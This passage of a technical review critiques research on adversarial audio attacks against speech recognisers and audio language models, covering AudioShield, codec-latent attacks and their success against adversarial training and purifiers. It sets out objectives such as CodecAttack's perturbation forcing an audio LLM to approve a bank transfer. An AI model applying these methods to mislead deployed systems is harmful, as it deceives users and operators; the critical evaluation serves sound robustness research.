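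One detector looks for traces of added noise by transcribing the start of a recording on its own and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript. The two tend to differ when the waveform has been perturbed. The detector found few such traces in SMACK's examples, scoring 0.53 on them and 0.92 on waveform examples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### AudioShield

SMACK needs several minutes and a thousand queries for each recording, and a person who wants to keep a phone call from being transcribed has neither. Jin, Cao and colleagues (*Whispering Under the Eaves*, 2025) designed AudioShield for this case. A caller speaks into a computer or phone, AudioShield alters the speech, and a virtual microphone passes it to the calling software. The person at the other end should understand the altered speech, while an eavesdropper who transcribes intercepted calls in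 bulk should get the wrong words.

AudioShield's perturbation has to transfer across recognisers, because the caller doesn't know which one the eavesdropper uses. It also has to be universal and computed in advance, because there is no time to search for a perturbation during a conversation.

It adds this perturbation in the latent space of VITS, a text-to-speech model that also has an encoder for recorded speech. Jin and colleagues chose VITS over three other models because it sounded good, had a fairly short delay, and could process speakers who were not in its training data. In use, the program encodes the speech, adds the stored δ and decodes the sum.

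To compute δ, they used 500 short LibriSpeech recordings and DeepSpeech2 as the surrogate. They picked a phrase t, such as "open the door", and solved

minimise the average of L(f(D(E(x) + δ + p)), t) + λ · L_sim(δ, E(xₜ)), with no entry of δ above τ in size

The average runs over recordings x and random noise p, and f is DeepSpeech2. The first term pushes the transcript of every recording towards t. The noise p keeps δ from depending on details of the few training recordings. The second term, weighted by λ, makes δ resemble the latent code of xₜ, a synthetic recording of the phrase.

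The search also starts from that code, scaled down to about the lowest level that DeepSpeech2 still recognises. AudioShield therefore in effect mixes a weak latent copy of "open the door" into everything the caller says. The aim is to make DeepSpeech2 transcribe that exact phrase, but any wrong transcript is enough on other recognisers. Adding the second term raised the success rate on iFlytek and Alibaba from around 55% to over 75%, and the rate on the other two commercial services also exceeded 75%.

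The main test used 2,000 recordings from VCTK, a collection of short sentences read aloud. Jin and colleagues counted a recording as protected if the CER was at least 50%. They compared AudioShield with three universal waveform perturbations: an untargeted one by Neekhara and colleagues, a targeted one by Zong and colleagues, and AdvDDoS, which inverts cepstral features to find noise that transfers. The table shows the percentage of recordings protected, the predicted quality and the average rating from 49 listeners.

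| Method | Google | Amazon | iFlytek | Alibaba | NISQA | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | 31% | 32% | 75% | 58% | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| Zong and colleagues | 63% | 50% | 50% | 51% | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| AdvDDoS | 31% | 19% | 40% | 64% | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| AudioShield | 91% | 78% | 80% | 81% | 2.45 | 2.91 |

The services had a WER of 3% to 4% on the original recordings and 83% to 90% on AudioShield's versions. For example, "I decided it is going to be William" became "no I have it is going to be all you". AudioShield also worked on Whisper-large-v3 (85% WER) and on two recognisers built around language models (77% and 80%).

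These figures are all for the phrase "open the door", and success varied by phrase. On iFlytek, where Jin and colleagues tried ten phrases, it ranged from 56% for "take a picture" to 82% for "turn on airplane mode", with an average of 70.6%. They left out recordings for which a service returned nothing, which may understate the protection, since an empty transcript protects a caller as well as a wrong one does. The comparison may also overstate the protection that δ adds, because it has no row for speech that went through VITS without δ and so doesn't show how many of the errors came from resynthesis alone.

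AudioShield sounds better than the three noise-based methods but much worse than clean speech, which had a NISQA score of 3.99. VITS on its own scored 3.84 when Jin and colleagues compared models, which suggests that δ causes most of the loss. They offer a mathematical bound as a guarantee of quality:

P(‖D(z₁) − D(z₂)‖∞ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − min(1, a²τ/r²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are two latent codes, and a is a limit on how strongly the decoder can amplify a change. The bound guarantees little. With τ = 0.5, as in the experiments, and r = 0.1, it is vacuous unless a is below 0.14. Also, r is the largest difference between audio samples, which is a poor guide to what people hear.

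For a phone call, it matters more whether the other person understands the words. The listeners rated quality and did not transcribe anything, so their scores measure this only indirectly. A rating of 2.91 out of 5 could mean that the speech is unpleasant but clear, or that one word in ten is lost.

In a live test, AudioShield protected eight or nine of the ten clips on each service. It added a delay of 409 milliseconds, compared with about 6 milliseconds for the noise-based methods. Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable, but if both callers used the program, each would wait more than 800 milliseconds extra for a reply. Sound quality was better than in the main test (NISQA 3.54), and 36 participants rated speech sent over Zoom at 3.61. Jin and colleagues do not explain the improvement.

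### Protection and disruption

Audio that shields a conversation from surveillance can also ruin the captions that a deaf participant relies on. Jin and colleagues discuss several such side effects. The caller's microphone may pick up bystanders who never agreed to have their speech altered. Protected speech played aloud in public may confuse nearby accessibility tools. Somebody could also record it and replay it to disrupt other people's devices, but Jin and colleagues consider this harm limited because nobody can use the speech to issue a particular command.

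As a safeguard, they say that users must apply for permission and promise not to misuse AudioShield. But they also published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it without asking, so the application form can do little to stop someone with bad intentions. Reporting the weakness to all four companies, with example recordings and possible countermeasures, was a more substantial precaution.

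Protecting speech from transcription also requires a higher success rate than disrupting it. Somebody who wants to corrupt a transcript can prepare several recordings, test them and use one that works. A caller can't do this, and a single correctly transcribed sentence may be the one that mattered. A success rate of 78% to 91% is therefore strong for an attack but gives callers only weak protection.

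An eavesdropper can also try more than one recogniser. Amazon's service alone got fewer than half the characters wrong in 22% of the recordings for which it returned text. If the four services failed independently, at least one would produce such a transcript for 54% of recordings. Their failures probably overlap, since all four receive the same audio, but the protection against all four together must still be lower than against any one of them. Jin and colleagues add that the wrong transcripts differ between services and often make no sense, which could alert the eavesdropper. An eavesdropper who stores a call can also try any recogniser built later.

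The case for AudioShield is stronger if the threat is bulk surveillance. An agency that transcribes millions of calls and searches them for keywords can't have people listen to every call that was transcribed wrongly. Wrong transcripts make its surveillance harder even if a determined listener could work out what was said in any single call. That benefit would shrink if the agency could automatically recognise AudioShield's output and set it aside for closer attention.

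Adversarial speech is easier to use for protection in audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) adds untargeted waveform perturbations to the puzzles so that recognisers transcribe them wrongly. The website makes the recordings in advance and can discard those that fail, and no private information leaks if a program solves one.

### Attacks inside a codec

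Attacks on recognisers can also use a diffusion model as the decoder, but its many denoising steps make each example slow to generate. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) give this delay as one reason for using a neural codec, which decodes in a single pass.

They also removed the search. With z = E(x) from the codec DAC, they trained a network G to output the perturbation directly:

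δ = clip(G(z + e) + αz)

The vector e encodes the result the attacker wants, α is a learned constant, and the clip limits every entry. Training needs the target's gradients, so the attack is white-box. After training, one pass through G produced an adversarial recording in 3.5 to 6.7 milliseconds, while Carlini and Wagner's method took 6 to 66 seconds.

The targets were classifiers and a speaker-verification system, not systems that transcribe whole sentences. The speaker-verification system accepted 99.8% of the recordings as the chosen speaker. Two background-sound classifiers returned the chosen label for 97% and 94% of recordings. A classifier of 35 spoken words did so for 78%, compared with 94% when an older network generated perturbations for the waveform. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that a single word in a one-second clip is harder to change through the latents than a speaker's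 identity or a continuous background sound.

The results include no measure of audio quality and no listening test, so the highest figure is hard to interpret. The attack may in effect have performed voice conversion. If people also heard the chosen speaker in the altered recordings, the system would have made the same judgement as a person. The comparison with PGD has a related weakness, because PGD had ten steps and a fixed peak limit of 0.01, and nothing ensured that its output and G's were equally audible.

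Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, compared latent and waveform attacks of equal strength on audio language models, which take speech or music as input and reply in text. The latent attack, CodecAttack, is designed to make the model output an exact sentence, such as one approving a bank transfer. It is white-box and works in the latent space of EnCodec, skipping the step that rounds latents to codebook entries.

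The finished recording is an ordinary audio file, and before it reaches the model it passes through a second codec, such as Opus, which internet calls use. CodecAttack prepares for this by including Opus in the search:

minimise the average of L(f(C_b(D(E(x) + δ))), y) over bitrates b, with no entry of δ above ε in size

Here f is the language model, y is the chosen sentence and C_b is compression by Opus at bitrate b. Opus has no usable gradient, so the program runs the real codec to compute the loss, but computes the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged.

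The control was a waveform attack, also trained through Opus, with the same optimiser, number of steps and SNR (about 5.8 decibels). The table gives the share of 50 bank-call recordings for which Qwen2-Audio output the exact sentence.

| Opus bitrate (thousand bits per second) | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on EnCodec latents | 10% | 44% | 50% | 80% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
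| Attack on the waveform | 2% | 18% | 16% | 24% | 22% | 26% | 26% |

The latent attack averaged 85.5% over the four highest bitrates for one model in one scenario, but the paper's summary gives this figure as an average over all models and scenarios. On the same bank calls, Audio Flamingo 3 output the chosen sentence for only 40% to 48% of recordings at 64 kbps and above. With interviews in Mandarin, no model exceeded 30% at the same perturbation limit.

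The table fits other explanations at least as well as Roh and colleagues' conclusion that the latent space makes the attack robust to compression. At 192 thousand bits per second Opus changes speech very little, yet the waveform attack succeeded on only 26% of recordings. Each attack kept just over 90% of the successes it had at 192 thousand when the bitrate fell to 64 thousand, and about 60% at 32 thousand. The large difference between them is therefore present before compression does much damage. The latent space may make it easier to find a perturbation that works, or training through low bitrates may have held the waveform search back at every bitrate. Testing both attacks on uncompressed audio would help separate these explanations, but the comparison does not include such a test.

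Perturbations this strong are also audible. At 5.8 decibels, δ has about a quarter of the energy of the speech. The bank calls had a mean PESQ score of 1.7 on a scale up to about 4.5, but a program that predicts intelligibility gave them 0.90 out of 1.

### Why a codec carries changes to its own latents

As a simplified example, suppose a codec takes two neighbouring samples, a and b, stores only their average m, and plays m twice. If an attacker adds 0.02 to a and subtracts 0.02 from b, the average stays the same, so the codec removes the perturbation completely. If the attacker instead adds 0.02 to m, both output samples shift by 0.02. Their average is still m + 0.02 when the output goes through the codec again, so the change survives any number of passes.

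The same holds for any codec that can re-encode its own output exactly, so that E(D(z)) = z for every latent z. Then

D(E(D(z + δ))) = D(z + δ)

and a second pass changes nothing. A waveform perturbation has no such protection. Whatever part of it the encoder ignores is absent from the latents, and the decoder can't restore it. Özer and colleagues' watermark tests showed the same pattern.

Real codecs only approximate this. They round latents to a limited set of values, so a small change may vanish and a larger one may be rounded to a different value. CodecAttack perturbs EnCodec's latents, but the perturbation has to pass through Opus, so the attack can work only if the two codecs also keep similar parts of the sound.

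Roh and colleagues found evidence that they do. About 88% of the energy of the latent perturbations lay below 4,000 Hz, where Opus uses most of its bits, compared with 70% for the waveform perturbations. Random changes to EnCodec's latents had about 92% of their energy there, so the decoder concentrates the perturbation at low frequencies whatever the attacker is trying to achieve. Within any one band, Opus preserved latent and waveform perturbations about equally well.

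This placement is not enough by itself at low bitrates. In a test with music, when Roh and colleagues left Opus out of the search, the latent attack succeeded on every uncompressed recording but on none at 32 kilobits per second or below. With Opus in the search, the attack succeeded on up to 60% of recordings at those bitrates.

After MP3 compression at 64 thousand bits per second or more, which the search had never used, the attack on Qwen2-Audio still succeeded on 74% to 90% of the bank calls. After AAC compression, the success rate was 2% for Qwen2-Audio, zero for Audio Flamingo 3, and between 54% and 66% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues attribute the failures to AAC's method for removing inaudible sounds, which strips out detail between about 1,000 and 2,500 Hz, where EnCodec's decoder has most of its influence. The perturbation survived better in music, because strong bass leads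 AAC to preserve more of it.

### The attacks compared

The audio quality of these attacks depends on more than the choice of generator. Liao and colleagues' examples scored 0.18 points lower on NISQA than clean speech, and AudioShield's scored 1.54 points lower. But Liao and colleagues computed a new δ for each recording, which took about ten seconds, while AudioShield applies one δ to every sentence so that it can work in real time. This difference may explain much of the gap, and VITS might do far better if δ were computed separately for each recording.

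| Attack | Space of the perturbation | Decoder | Target | Access | Audio quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | WavLM features | HiFi-GAN | recognisers | gradients of a surrogate | NISQA 3.53 (clean: 3.71) |
| Qu and colleagues | hidden variables of a speech synthesiser | the synthesiser | recognisers | gradients | described as natural; no original to compare |
| Yu and colleagues | prosody vector | WaveGlow | recognisers, speaker recognition | queries to the target | listeners 3.58 of 5 (originals: 3.77) |
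| Cheng and colleagues | Tacotron 2 text vectors | Tacotron 2 and a vocoder | commercial recognisers, voice assistants | queries to the target | meant to be unintelligible |
| Jin and colleagues | VITS latents | VITS | recognisers, voice assistants | gradients of a surrogate | NISQA 2.45 (clean: 3.99) |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | DAC latents | DAC | sound classifiers, speaker verification | gradients of the target | no scores |
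| Roh and colleagues | EnCodec latents | EnCodec | audio language models | gradients of the target | PESQ 1.7 of about 4.5 (bank calls) |

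## Results against defended recognisers

Liao and colleagues support the feature-vocoder attack mainly with results against defended recognisers. They tested it and the five older attacks on Whisper-small in nine conditions: with no defence, after each of four forms of adversarial training, and behind each of four input defences (a low-pass filter, WaveGuard, AudioPure and a voting scheme). They used English recordings from LibriSpeech and Mandarin recordings from AISHELL-1.

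They computed every attack on the undefended Whisper-small and gave the same audio to each defended version. They also fixed each attack's settings before looking at any result from a defended model, so no attack could adjust to a defence.

### The margins

On English, the feature-vocoder attack caused a WER of 75.4% with no defence. Under adversarial training it caused 67.2% to 71.3%, while the best of the other five attacks reached 30% to 39%, an advantage Liao and colleagues summarise as 36.2 points. Their attack caused a WER of 70.9% against AudioPure, 28.5 points more than VMI-FGSM, and it caused 68.4% against the low-pass filter.

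The attack has no clear advantage against the other defences. With WaveGuard, the error rate was 57.0% for the attack and 55.4% for VMI-FGSM. With the voting scheme, it was 78.6% for the attack and 79.5% for Muting Whisper. Differences this small could be chance. If the error rates of single recordings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 999 recordings has a standard error of 30/√999 ≈ 0.95 points, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Testing the attacks on the same recordings, as was done here, usually reduces the uncertainty in the difference, but Liao and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

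The table gives the CER on Mandarin, in per cent. The last column is the feature-vocoder attack's result minus the highest of the other five.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | Muting Whisper | SlothSpeech | Feature-vocoder | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 69.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 94.5 | 53.1 | 72.3 | −22.2 |
| Adversarial training, form 1 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 31.3 | 5.9 | 14.3 | 66.6 | +35.3 |
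| Adversarial training, form 2 | 5.9 | 14.9 | 23.7 | 31.9 | 6.1 | 11.3 | 66.1 | +34.2 |
| Adversarial training, form 3 | 5.7 | 15.2 | 28.3 | 35.6 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 66.1 | +30.5 |
| Adversarial training, form 4 | 5.2 | 17.4 | 23.3 | 40.4 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 65.5 | +25.1 |
| Low-pass filter | 10.0 | 26.3 | 51.7 | 43.4 | 6.7 | 36.0 | 72.1 | +20.4 |
| WaveGuard | 7.7 | 12.7 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 6.9 | 31.9 | 70.3 | +10.9 |
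| AudioPure | 27.7 | 26.7 | 33.5 | 43.7 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 69.9 | +26.2 |
| Voting | 5.8 | 64.3 | 74.2 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 | 75.3 | −4.5 |

Adversarial training lowered the CER by 40 to 49 points under VMI-FGSM, but by only 6 or 7 under the feature-vocoder attack. This difference is the paper's strongest result, and it appears in both languages and with all four forms of training.

### An inconsistent baseline

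In the Mandarin results for AudioPure, clean recordings had a CER of 27.7%, while recordings with the Muting Whisper prefix had a CER of only 6.0%. This is unexpected, because an attack shouldn't reduce errors. The low-pass filter and WaveGuard show the same reversal on a smaller scale, whereas all four forms of adversarial training show the expected lower CER on clean recordings.

Either number could be wrong. PGD and SlothSpeech scored 26.7% and 20.2% behind AudioPure, which fits the 27.7% and suggests that the purifier itself caused most of the errors. Another diffusion purifier did similar damage in the *TransferBreaker* experiments, where it raised the WER of a fine-tuned Whisper-medium on clean speech from 9.6% to 23.1% in Polish and from 12.5% to 29.4% in Portuguese. But Bai and colleagues found that AudioPure did not harm Whisper's transcripts of clean English. The prefix might also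 have a real effect, for instance if the purifier damages the start of every recording, so that it damages the prefix instead of the speech.

The feature-vocoder attack's 69.9% is high whichever baseline is correct, but the attack accounts for 42 points of it if the true baseline is 27.7%, and 64 points if the baseline is about 6%.

### The argument in steps

Liao and colleagues conclude that current robustness tests have a blind spot. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

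1. People accept the adversarial audio as normal speech and hear the right words.
2. The defences work against waveform attacks.
3. The same defences fail against the feature-vocoder attack.
4. So a test that uses only waveform attacks overstates the security of a defended recogniser.

The evidence about listeners is fairly good for English, because volunteers transcribed the adversarial recordings with a WER of 5.47%. Liao and colleagues score Mandarin by CER instead, so the listener test apparently didn't include Mandarin. This gap matters because pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin. For example, *mā* (high level tone) means "mother" and *mǎ* (low, dipping tone) means "horse". If a perturbation changed a word by changing its tone, a recogniser that transcribed the new word correctly would still be marked wrong. This probably explains few of the errors, since Liao and colleagues show one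 example whose pitch contour stays close to the original, but only listeners could confirm it.

### Whether the attacks had equal strength

The defences' failure against the feature-vocoder attack is meaningful only if that attack is not simply stronger than the others. Limits on audio samples and on WavLM features have no common unit, so Liao and colleagues rely on the tuning rule described earlier, which picked each attack's most damaging setting above a common quality threshold of 2.5.

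The range of budgets tested, as well as the quality threshold, limited the attacks. PGD was tested at five budgets from 0.001 to 0.02, and the selection rule gave the largest. Its lowest quality score there was 2.76, so a larger budget might also have passed the threshold and caused more errors. MI-FGSM also ended at 0.02, but its scores of 2.52 on two predictors were barely above the threshold.

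Liao and colleagues probably did not run their own attack at full strength either. The selection rule puts errors ahead of quality, and they found that a lighter quality penalty gave slightly more errors. Yet they kept the penalty weight at 1, with every quality score at 2.95 or above. If the tuning recordings gave similar results to the test recordings, the rule would have led to a lighter penalty unless that lowered quality below 2.5. So the tuning does not seem to have inflated the feature-vocoder attack's error rates.

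The quality predictors are a weaker part of the comparison. Huang and Toda note that negligible noise on a waveform can cause a large difference in predicted quality, so a common threshold may penalise waveform attacks for changes that listeners would tolerate. The predictors may instead favour generated audio. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026), a network trained to raise predicted quality by changing the latents of the codec EnCodec produced mean gains of 0.19 points on SSL-MOS, a predictor built on wav2vec 2.0, and 0.14 on UTMOS.

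The second figure is close to the 0.17 points that the feature-vocoder attack lost on UTMOS, so a bias that large could hide about half of the true loss, but it could not explain why MI-FGSM scored more than a point lower. The feature-vocoder attack never optimises a predictor's score, so there is little reason to expect the full bias.

### How well the defences worked to begin with

The voting scheme fails the second premise. On Mandarin, it lowered the CER from VMI-FGSM by half a point and from PGD by 5 points, while SlothSpeech caused slightly more errors with voting than without. Only Muting Whisper lost much of its effect, and it still caused a CER of 75%. Because voting doesn't stop these waveform attacks, testing the new attack against it can't show that the attack gets past a defence that stops the older ones.

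It is also unclear what "PVP Vote" is, because Liao and colleagues do not appear to describe it or cite a source for the name. The initials match *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* by Pizarro, Narasimhan and Fischer (2026). Their defence runs a recogniser at different numerical precisions, storing numbers in 32 bits or in one of two 16-bit formats. An adversarial example made at one precision often fails at another because it depends on fine numerical details. Pizarro and colleagues either pick the precision at random or flag recordings whose transcripts differ between precisions. They do not take a vote, though one would be easy to add.

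The other candidate is the ROVER voting of Olivier and Raj, whose paper Liao and colleagues do cite. The results fit varying precision better, because random noise strong enough to disturb an attack should also have disrupted the faint prefix of Muting Whisper. Such noise would probably also have raised the CER on clean Mandarin, but the CER fell from 6.3% to 5.8%.

If the scheme does vary precision, the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks would explain its failure. Pizarro and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which succeed only if the recogniser returns the attacker's exact sentence. A Whisper model trained at 32 bits did so for every example at 32 bits, but its output had a WER of 79% relative to the attacker's sentence in one 16-bit format and 66% in the other. That counts as a success for the defence even if the new transcript is also wrong. The attacks in Liao and colleagues'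 comparison are untargeted and only have to cause errors, and a vote among several wrong transcripts usually gives another wrong transcript.

WaveGuard raises a different difficulty, because it is a detector. Hussain and colleagues judged it by how many recordings it classified correctly. Liao and colleagues report an error rate, which evidently comes from transcribing the audio after WaveGuard's transformation, so their table does not show whether WaveGuard would have flagged the recordings. The numbers do allow a partial answer. Let d be the number of word edits between two transcripts, y the correct transcript, C the recogniser and g the transformation. Edit counts obey the triangle inequality:

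d(C(x), C(g(x))) ≥ d(C(x), y) − d(C(g(x)), y)

On English, the two terms on the right average 75.4 and 57.0 edits per 100 spoken words, so the transcripts from before and after the transformation must differ by at least 18 edits per 100 words on average. WaveGuard checks for this kind of disagreement, so it might well detect a good share of these examples even though it cannot repair them. On Mandarin the bound is only 2 edits per 100 characters, which doesn't show whether the transcripts differ enough for WaveGuard to detect, because two transcripts with the same error rate can still be completely different.

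Adversarial training and purification partly protect against waveform attacks. The *TransferBreaker* experiments measured this independently on Whisper-medium. The attacker computed the perturbation either on the public model, as in Liao and colleagues' test, or on the defended model itself. The table gives the WER for Polish, then Portuguese.

| Defence | Clean speech | Attack computed on the public model | Attack computed on the defended model |
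|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 9.6%, 12.5% | 86.7%, 83.6% | – |
| Speech denoiser | 10.9%, 14.2% | 64.2%, 62.5% | – |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1%, 29.4% | 51.8%, 54.4% | – |
| Adversarial training | 12.9%, 16.1% | 44.0%, 42.9% | 57.0%, 57.8% |

Adversarial training halved the WER under the transferred attack, which broadly agrees with the WER of 30% to 39% in Liao and colleagues' English results. But the same model had a WER of 57% to 58% when the attacker used that model's gradients. Liao and colleagues' results therefore probably understate how much a waveform attack can raise the WER of an adversarially trained recogniser. If using the recogniser's own gradients added a similar 13 to 15 points there, the best waveform attacks would reach a WER of roughly 43% to 54%. The feature-vocoder attack's 67% to 71% would still be higher, but its margin would shrink by more than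 a third.

The perturbations behind those numbers were also much fainter. *TransferBreaker* limits the perturbation at each sample to √(P / 10^2.7), where P is the average power of the speech. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.06, the limit is 0.0027, about a seventh of the 0.02 that Liao and colleagues allowed PGD. The languages and models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a careful search at a small budget did about as much damage as the best of the louder attacks, which suggests that a stronger optimiser might have narrowed the margin further.

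### The missing training budget

Liao and colleagues do not appear to state the perturbation budget they used in adversarial training, so a reader can't tell which changes the defended models had learned to tolerate. If training covered changes of up to 0.02, the waveform attacks fell inside the set of changes covered in training, and the feature-vocoder examples almost certainly fell outside it. The result would then clearly show that protection inside the set does not extend beyond it. If training covered changes of only up to 0.002, the waveform attacks were outside the set too, yet the models resisted them. Being outside the set would then not be enough to explain why the feature-vocoder attack succeeded.

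On Mandarin, all four forms of adversarial training lowered the error rate on clean speech, from 6.3% to between 5.2% and 5.9%. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean speech somewhat, as in the *TransferBreaker* results, so the training here may have been mild. Extra training on suitable data could also explain the improvement.

Other recent papers report the budget, which makes their results easier to judge. *TransferBreaker* trained its defended models on ten-step attacks at an SNR of 22 decibels and tested them on 50-step attacks at 27 decibels. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* reports a limit of 0.002, with 50 PGD steps in testing but only five or ten in training, and notes that its defended predictors were therefore trained on weaker attacks than those used to test them.

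### A target that shares the surrogate's architecture

Whisper-small is both the surrogate and the main target. With an input defence, the recogniser is the same model the attacker used to compute the perturbation. After adversarial training, the recogniser has different weights but the same architecture, and it presumably started from the same weights. A shared starting point helps an attacker a great deal. Across the four models and three languages in *TransferBreaker*, waveform attacks computed on a public model raised the average WER of its ordinary fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%.

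The main table therefore describes an attacker who knows the recogniser but not the defence. This is closer to white-box access than Liao and colleagues imply by calling their method "black-box", and their attack caused fewer errors on recognisers with other architectures. All six attacks relied on the same knowledge of the recogniser, so it does not explain the margin between them.

Comparison with a Whisper-small given ordinary fine-tuning would make the adversarial-training results easier to interpret, because any retraining changes the weights and may disrupt an attack fitted to the old ones. On English, every form of adversarial training reduced the WER under the Muting Whisper prefix from 99.5% to about 6%. The model may have learned to resist the attack, or the prefix may only have stopped fitting the model. For attacks resembling PGD, the Polish and Portuguese results suggest that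 the adversarial examples themselves matter, since ordinary fine-tuning left the WER above 80%.

The other is vocoder speech without an attack, for which Liao and colleagues measured a WER of 6.6% on the undefended model but give no figure for the defended ones. A model trained on hiss-like perturbations could conceivably cope worse with vocoder artefacts, but the effect would have to be very large to explain error rates near 70%.

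No independent replication of these results, and no reply from the developers of the defences, seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest independent work is *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), which presents a testing tool called GATAS. The tool blends the internal codes that a text-to-speech model uses for individual speech sounds, and searches for natural-sounding audio that a recogniser mistranscribes. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues report a success rate of 98%, with less distortion than the attacks they compared it with. This supports the idea that changes inside a speech generator can produce natural-sounding audio that misleads recognisers. It doesn't confirm how well the feature-vocoder attack works against adversarial training or AudioPure, because GATAS uses a different generator and search.

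### Broken, or outside what the defence promised

A high error rate on a defended recogniser may mean that the defence fails under conditions its developers claimed it covered, or that the attack falls outside those conditions, in which case their claim can still be true.

The same problem arose earlier in image research. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) attacked two handwritten-digit classifiers that had mathematical certificates of robustness. For 94.2% of the test images, the better classifier provably kept the correct label under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues generated new digits with a neural network and searched for ones that the classifier got wrong. People assigned 88.8% of these to the intended digit. The certificate remained valid because it covers small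 changes to existing images, and these images had no original. They wrote that the result "does not mean the original defense is broken".

Ordinary pixel noise could also fall outside the certified set. PGD with a limit of 0.31 per pixel succeeded 86% of the time against the weaker of the two classifiers. The generator matters more for speech, because a vocoder can change the waveform far more than inaudible noise could.

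Liao and colleagues' results for adversarial training fit the second meaning. The training objective covers a stated set of changes to the samples, and their table doesn't show that the defended models lost their resistance to changes within that set. Calling these models broken would require a successful attack within the training budget. *TransferBreaker* comes closer to showing this, since a waveform attack fainter than the training perturbations still caused a WER of 57%.

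Olivier and Raj describe their strongest model as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise, and breakable only with very high distortion. Taken literally, this claim would be consistent with feature-vocoder examples, which contain no separate noise and may have very high distortion by SNR even when they sound clean. But a user who took it to mean that audio has to sound bad before the recogniser fails would be misled.

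WaveGuard's developers claim that it detects adversarial inputs in general, so a failure to flag these recordings would be evidence against that claim, but nobody has reported testing it on them. AudioPure's developers also present it as a defence against adversarial audio without limiting the kind of attack, although its design assumes that added noise will drown out the perturbation. The error rate of about 70% with AudioPure is evidence against this broad claim, at least for transcribing sentences with Whisper-small.

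A developer can accurately report a WER of 35% under waveform PGD with a limit of 0.02, but that figure is not the recogniser's error rate under attack in general. Liao and colleagues' results for adversarial training on Whisper-small show that the two can differ by more than 30 points.

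## Why the examples transfer between recognisers

Adversarial examples often transfer between image classifiers, but early results for speech were discouraging. The survey *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) reports that most papers on speech attacks did not test transfer, and that attempts in those that did had largely failed. Targeted attacks did worst. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) cites an earlier test on DeepSpeech2 models in which transferred examples had a word-level success rate of 0%, even between models with the same training settings.

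Researchers disagreed about the cause. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the robustness of the perturbation may matter more than the similarity of the two models, and that the failed examples may have fitted DeepSpeech too closely. Its main evidence is CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. The search for CommanderSong's examples included random noise, and the examples transferred from the open-source recogniser Kaldi to iFlytek's service.

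### What self-supervised pretraining changes

Olivier and colleagues tested recognisers built on self-supervised encoders and got the opposite result. They took 85 LibriSpeech recordings and assigned each a wrong sentence of similar length, such as "what can this mean she said to herself". They used a wav2vec 2.0 and a HuBERT recogniser together to compute noise about 30 decibels below the speech, and kept the version that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec. They then ran the files through twelve other recognisers.

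Targeted success is 1 minus the WER relative to the attacker's sentence, so 50% means roughly half the words were right. It was 50% to 81% on six recognisers whose encoders had learned from the same kind of audiobook speech as the surrogates, and about 20% on two whose encoders had learned partly or wholly from other speech. It was only 6% to 8% on four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, and louder noise lowered it to 1% to 4%, so these few matching words were probably coincidence.

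Errors in general transferred much more widely than the chosen sentences did. Measured against the correct transcript, the WER was at least 100% on all eight pretrained recognisers and still between 63% and 91% on the other four. An untargeted attack such as the feature-vocoder attack therefore has an easier test to pass than the one behind the older belief.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on 60,000 hours of unlabelled speech, on 960 hours, or not at all. All were then trained to transcribe using the same 960 hours of labelled speech. The table gives targeted success by character. Values above about 20% indicate partial success, because two random sentences agree on 15% to 20% of their characters.

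| Noise computed on | Base, 960 h | Large, 960 h | Large, 60,000 h | Base, none | Large, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 h | 96.4% | 44.6% | 29.2% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Large, 960 h | 47.1% | 67.0% | 25.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Large, 60,000 h | 44.7% | 37.3% | 97.1% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Base, none | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 99.6% | 22.9% |
| Large, none | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 19.1% | 99.9% |

The models without pretraining were also less accurate, with WERs of 9.1% and 11.3% on clean speech, which could have affected the comparison. Olivier and colleagues therefore added a pretrained Base model trained on only ten hours of labelled speech, which had a WER of 11.1%. Noise computed on either Large pretrained model reached 43% on it, about as much as on the accurate Base model, so low accuracy does not explain why the noise transferred poorly to the models without pretraining. But noise computed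 on the ten-hour model reached only 13% and 6% on the two Large ones, so pretraining alone did not make a model a good surrogate.

Olivier and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples transfer from one model to another only if both had self-supervised pretraining. Their experiment supports this for attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence and for models of the wav2vec 2.0 type, but not for attacks that cause transcription errors in general.

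### Why a chosen sentence is harder to transfer

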